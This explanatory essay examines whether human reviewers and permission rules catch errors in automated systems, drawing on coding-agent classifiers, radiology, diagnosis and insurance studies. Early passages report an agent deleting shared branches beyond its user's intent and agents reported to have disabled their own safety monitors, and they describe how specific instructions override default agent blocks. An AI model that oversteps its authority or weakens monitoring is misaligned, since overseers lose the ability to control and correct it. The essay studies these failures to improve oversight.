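A trial run can show that a command will delete 12 branches (separate lines of work on the code), but not whether the user wants them gone. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deleted branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Settling this requires judging what the user had in mind, what the team usually means by "clean up" and whether a colleague still needed the work.

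In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review) without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the shared history and can erase other people's work. But if nobody else works on the branch, some programmers would expect a force-push as part of the job.

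Anthropic replaces much of this judgement with a rule. According to its configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. For a few actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organisation, no approval in the conversation is enough.

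The rule resembles the tiler's contract, which required written approval for extra work. It is easier to apply than a standard such as "what the user meant", but it sometimes blocks work that the user wanted. If answering a question takes 20 seconds and redoing lost work takes eight hours, asking is worthwhile if the chance that the user doesn't want the action exceeds 0.07%. That assumes the user reads the question, and needless questions can make the necessary ones less useful. If the user catches only 5% of the bad requests, as the testers did late in a session, the threshold rises to 1.4%.

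Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested authorisation separately by changing only the permission for the same action. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while somebody's delegation of authority is active, but not after they withdraw it. Two of eight automated reviewers decided all 160 test cases correctly. Three others both allowed forbidden actions and blocked permitted ones, and a filter designed for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

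A second reviewer didn't necessarily help. On 1,215 requests with answers fixed by formal access rules, one model wrongly approved a single request. Requiring another model to agree removed that mistake but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. These tests also didn't cover the hardest case, in which permissions aren't written down. Even with written permissions, three security experts initially disagreed on 14 of the 200 situations that Jing and colleagues wrote.

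*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, possibly because they read routine instructions as permission. Claude Code's default rules block an agent from switching off logging or changing its own permissions, but a sufficiently specific instruction overrides most default blocks. An organisation that never wants an agent to take these actions can add them to the list of actions that no instruction in a conversation can authorise.

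## Whether human reviewers correct automated recommendations

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. The designs described so far rely on loan officers, tax officials and arbitrators to catch the software's mistakes, much as the experiment relied on its testers. That works only if reviewers have time to look, notice errors, and improve the results when they override the software.

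Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 110 of its decisions, and 45 of these overrides correct a mistake. The reviewer has fixed nearly half the errors but reversed 65 correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 120 mistakes instead of 100. When there are only two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

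### Noticing errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

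*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Radiologists would probably learn to distrust a real product that was wrong so often, but in this experiment even the very experienced ones followed wrong suggestions more than half the time.

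Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for their reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, so the bad advice probably lowered scores more among those who read it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't prevent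 the drop in scores.

People notice an error much more easily when a check or warning flags it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes passed every check despite containing a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the review worked. The missing covenants in the Austrian loan file were also a silent defect, because the software gave no warning about them.

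### When combinations beat both people and AI

Reviewers can notice some of an AI's errors and still not improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

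The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The first two rows below come from one experiment that used the same design for both tasks. The third comes from a deception study described later.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
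|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Spotting false statements about someone's plans | 69% | 50% | 51% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They didn't test this, but it fits the first two rows, where the AI's accuracy was the same and only the people's skill differed.

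If they are right, reviewers will do harm on more tasks as models improve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Across 171 comparisons, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The uncertainty range (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps with the earlier one, so this isn't evidence that the losses have grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. But the result agrees with the earlier analysis, which is reassuring because the two used almost entirely different studies.

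*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it.

The experiments may understate what professionals can add. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that some researchers give expert tasks to untrained online workers, and others withhold information that people would have in practice. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, and a banker may know a client's plans. There is little reason to expect help from a reviewer who sees only what the model saw and is worse at interpreting it.

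### Assisting radiologists or dividing the cases

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how much extra information helps radiologists. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess old chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's probability of disease, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The AI did not have access to the history. The researchers compared each assessment with the combined view of five experienced specialists.

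The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' assessments closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The probabilities improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong and worsened them when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information much less weight than their own (0.26 against 0.88 in the statistical model), which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's information as independent of their own. If a radiologist and the AI both react to the same faint shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is hardly better evidence than either opinion alone, but the radiologists counted the shadow twice. Double counting can make an assessment worse than it was without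 the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only have wasted some of its value.

They then calculated who should handle each case. If missing a disease is serious enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of the cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's answer. The AI should decide the rest alone. Compared with a radiologist reading everything, this would reduce errors and save $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs. The calculation reuses the experiment's results, and nobody has tried the arrangement on patients. It also assumes that radiologists wouldn't change how they read once they knew that the AI was handling the easy cases.

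Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have urged imaging groups to divide the work, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results. The experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results.

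Dividing cases between a program and people works only if people judge the cases they receive better than the program would. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the coming week, some of them invented. A program correctly classified 69% of the test statements as true or false. When people could freely overrule it, accuracy fell to 51%. On average, they reversed just over half of its classifications, and only about a third of the reversals were right. They mostly changed "false" to "true", because people tend to believe what they read. When they could adjust the program's score by at most ten points on a 100-point scale, accuracy was 67%.

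Kleinberg and Verschuere also looked at the 180 statements about which the program was least sure. It was right about 62% of these, people working alone about 53% and people who could overrule it about 55%. These differences could be due to chance, and the reviewers had judged all kinds of statements rather than only the uncertain ones, so this wasn't a real test of routing. Still, it suggests that a case the software is unsure about may be no easier for a person. The radiologists could draw on their skill and the patient's history when the AI was unsure, while the people judging these statements were guessing.

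### Screeners, radiologists and judges at work

Child welfare provides some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. For a time, an unnoticed technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores screeners saw with recalculated, correct ones. It finds that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

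The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so a low score for an alarming case could strike them as odd. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had little beyond the image. The county's experience doesn't show that the overrides made children safer, because nobody knows what would have happened in most of the families that the screeners left alone. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that screeners narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, from 20 percentage points under the score alone to 9. That is a reason to value the screeners' role, but it doesn't establish that their decisions were better.

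How often reviewers reject AI recommendations can also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced AI to find blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking; the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Some radiologists continued to reject half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have been using the AI poorly.

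*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky in which judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits.

### Refusals in seconds

Reviewers cannot correct a recommendation if they do not open the file. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. A program checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that the process let it pay doctors faster.

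At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 73 doctors over the two months. Cigna had never given its doctors enough time to question the program, so the problem was not that they trusted it too much.

Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician, not software alone, to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. But a doctor had also signed each of Cigna's refusals. The law's requirement to consider the patient's own medical history is more useful, because a 1.2-second review is too short for that. The law would be stronger if insurers also had to report how long their reviews took.

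Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, began a test called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations and skin substitutes. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who overrules the software's advice to refuse reduces the company's earnings. Requiring human review does not remove that incentive. Medicare could counter it by sending a random sample of refusals to clinicians who have no stake in the savings, and publishing how often they disagree with the original decision.

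Other organisations say openly that they lack the staff for human review. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts in staff and contractors. Rojas was speaking about IT work, not about farm loans or food benefits. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal access and the department monitored its networks continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping people involved.

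Many organisations nevertheless depend on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the output. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%. With 10,000 cases a month, the second system would need 960 more reviews, which an organisation that compared only accuracy would not anticipate.

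### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial system, and to blame the front-line official when it goes wrong. On this view, requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it, because without the requirement the agency would have to defend the system itself.

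Before agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all for that decision and to produce evidence that their staff can oversee it. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a recent case in which human involvement leaves some of a system's errors uncorrected and also exempts it from other safeguards. US agencies must apply extra safeguards, such as impact assessments and a chance to appeal, when an AI system is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security has declared that several of its immigration enforcement tools don't meet this definition because staff don't rely fully on the output. One is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person.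 Agents can check an alert when they arrive, which may correct false alarms, but they can't review what the tower didn't flag.

One reply to Green is that reviewers sometimes correct algorithms' mistakes, as the screeners in Allegheny County did. This answers the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but Green could accept it, since the county could offer that record as the evidence he asks for. Another reply, that weak review is better than none, holds for a driver whose account an employee restores, but not for someone whose correct approval a reviewer overturns, or when a bad system was approved because review was promised.

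A better reply is that people want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. A benefit claimant may want to explain something that doesn't fit on a form to somebody with the authority to act on it. An agency can't easily measure that benefit in advance. Green's proposal would also take time, and a determined agency could fill in his evidence form with claims as empty as its current promises of oversight. Even so, his central demand is reasonable. If an agency says a system is safe because people review its recommendations, it should be able to show how many errors those reviewers catch. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about companies, which can use "human in the loop" to mean almost anything.

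### Remedies for weak review

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is the best supported of the simple remedies. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance in experiments. Germany's PRAIM screening study used a version in which the safety-net alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan normal. In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score first and the results were still good, so good results don't depend on the order alone.

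Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't teach them to use that answer well. In one part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists always assessed a patient without the AI before they saw its probabilities, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the assessments. Deciding first also saves no time, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. It therefore suits an organisation that sends people a small share of difficult cases better than one that wants a quick check of everything.

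A warning about doubtful answers requires less work from the reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, or what happens when the light is green and the answer is wrong. Because half the recommendations contained errors, the warnings were also more useful than they would be in a clinic where the model is nearly always right.

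The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while in the 2026 one, AI with explanations was associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Trusting the Tool* offers a plausible way to reconcile such results: explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make an answer easy to check. For example, "This applicant is high risk because of weak cash flow" sounds convincing but is hard to verify, while a reviewer can check "The accounts show a loss of €40,000 on page 12" in a few seconds.

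Seeded test cases, which contain a known error, measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports use them by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked the same way. If a loan officer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the officer's true detection rate is probably between 59% and 87%. This is far more informative than an override rate. The bank must remove the planted errors before they affect a customer.

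Seeding errors may also improve the review, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors are also rare for someone reviewing very accurate software. Planting errors makes them less rare, though planting too many could lead reviewers to override correct answers. Seeding also tests only for errors that somebody has thought of, so it can't replace a random audit.

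The case for limiting caseloads is mostly indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that experiment didn't test a limit. The arithmetic still favours a limit. Suppose 5% of an official's cases contain an error, and the official catches 10% of the errors when spending two minutes on each case and 60% when spending ten. In eight hours, the official would correct 1.2 errors in 240 cases at the faster pace, and 1.44 in 48 cases at the slower one. If the software can pick out 48 cases of which 15% contain errors, the official would correct more than four at the slower pace. The other 192 cases would then go out without a signature, and the agency would have to defend the software's error rate on those cases instead of pointing to a reviewer who had two minutes for each.
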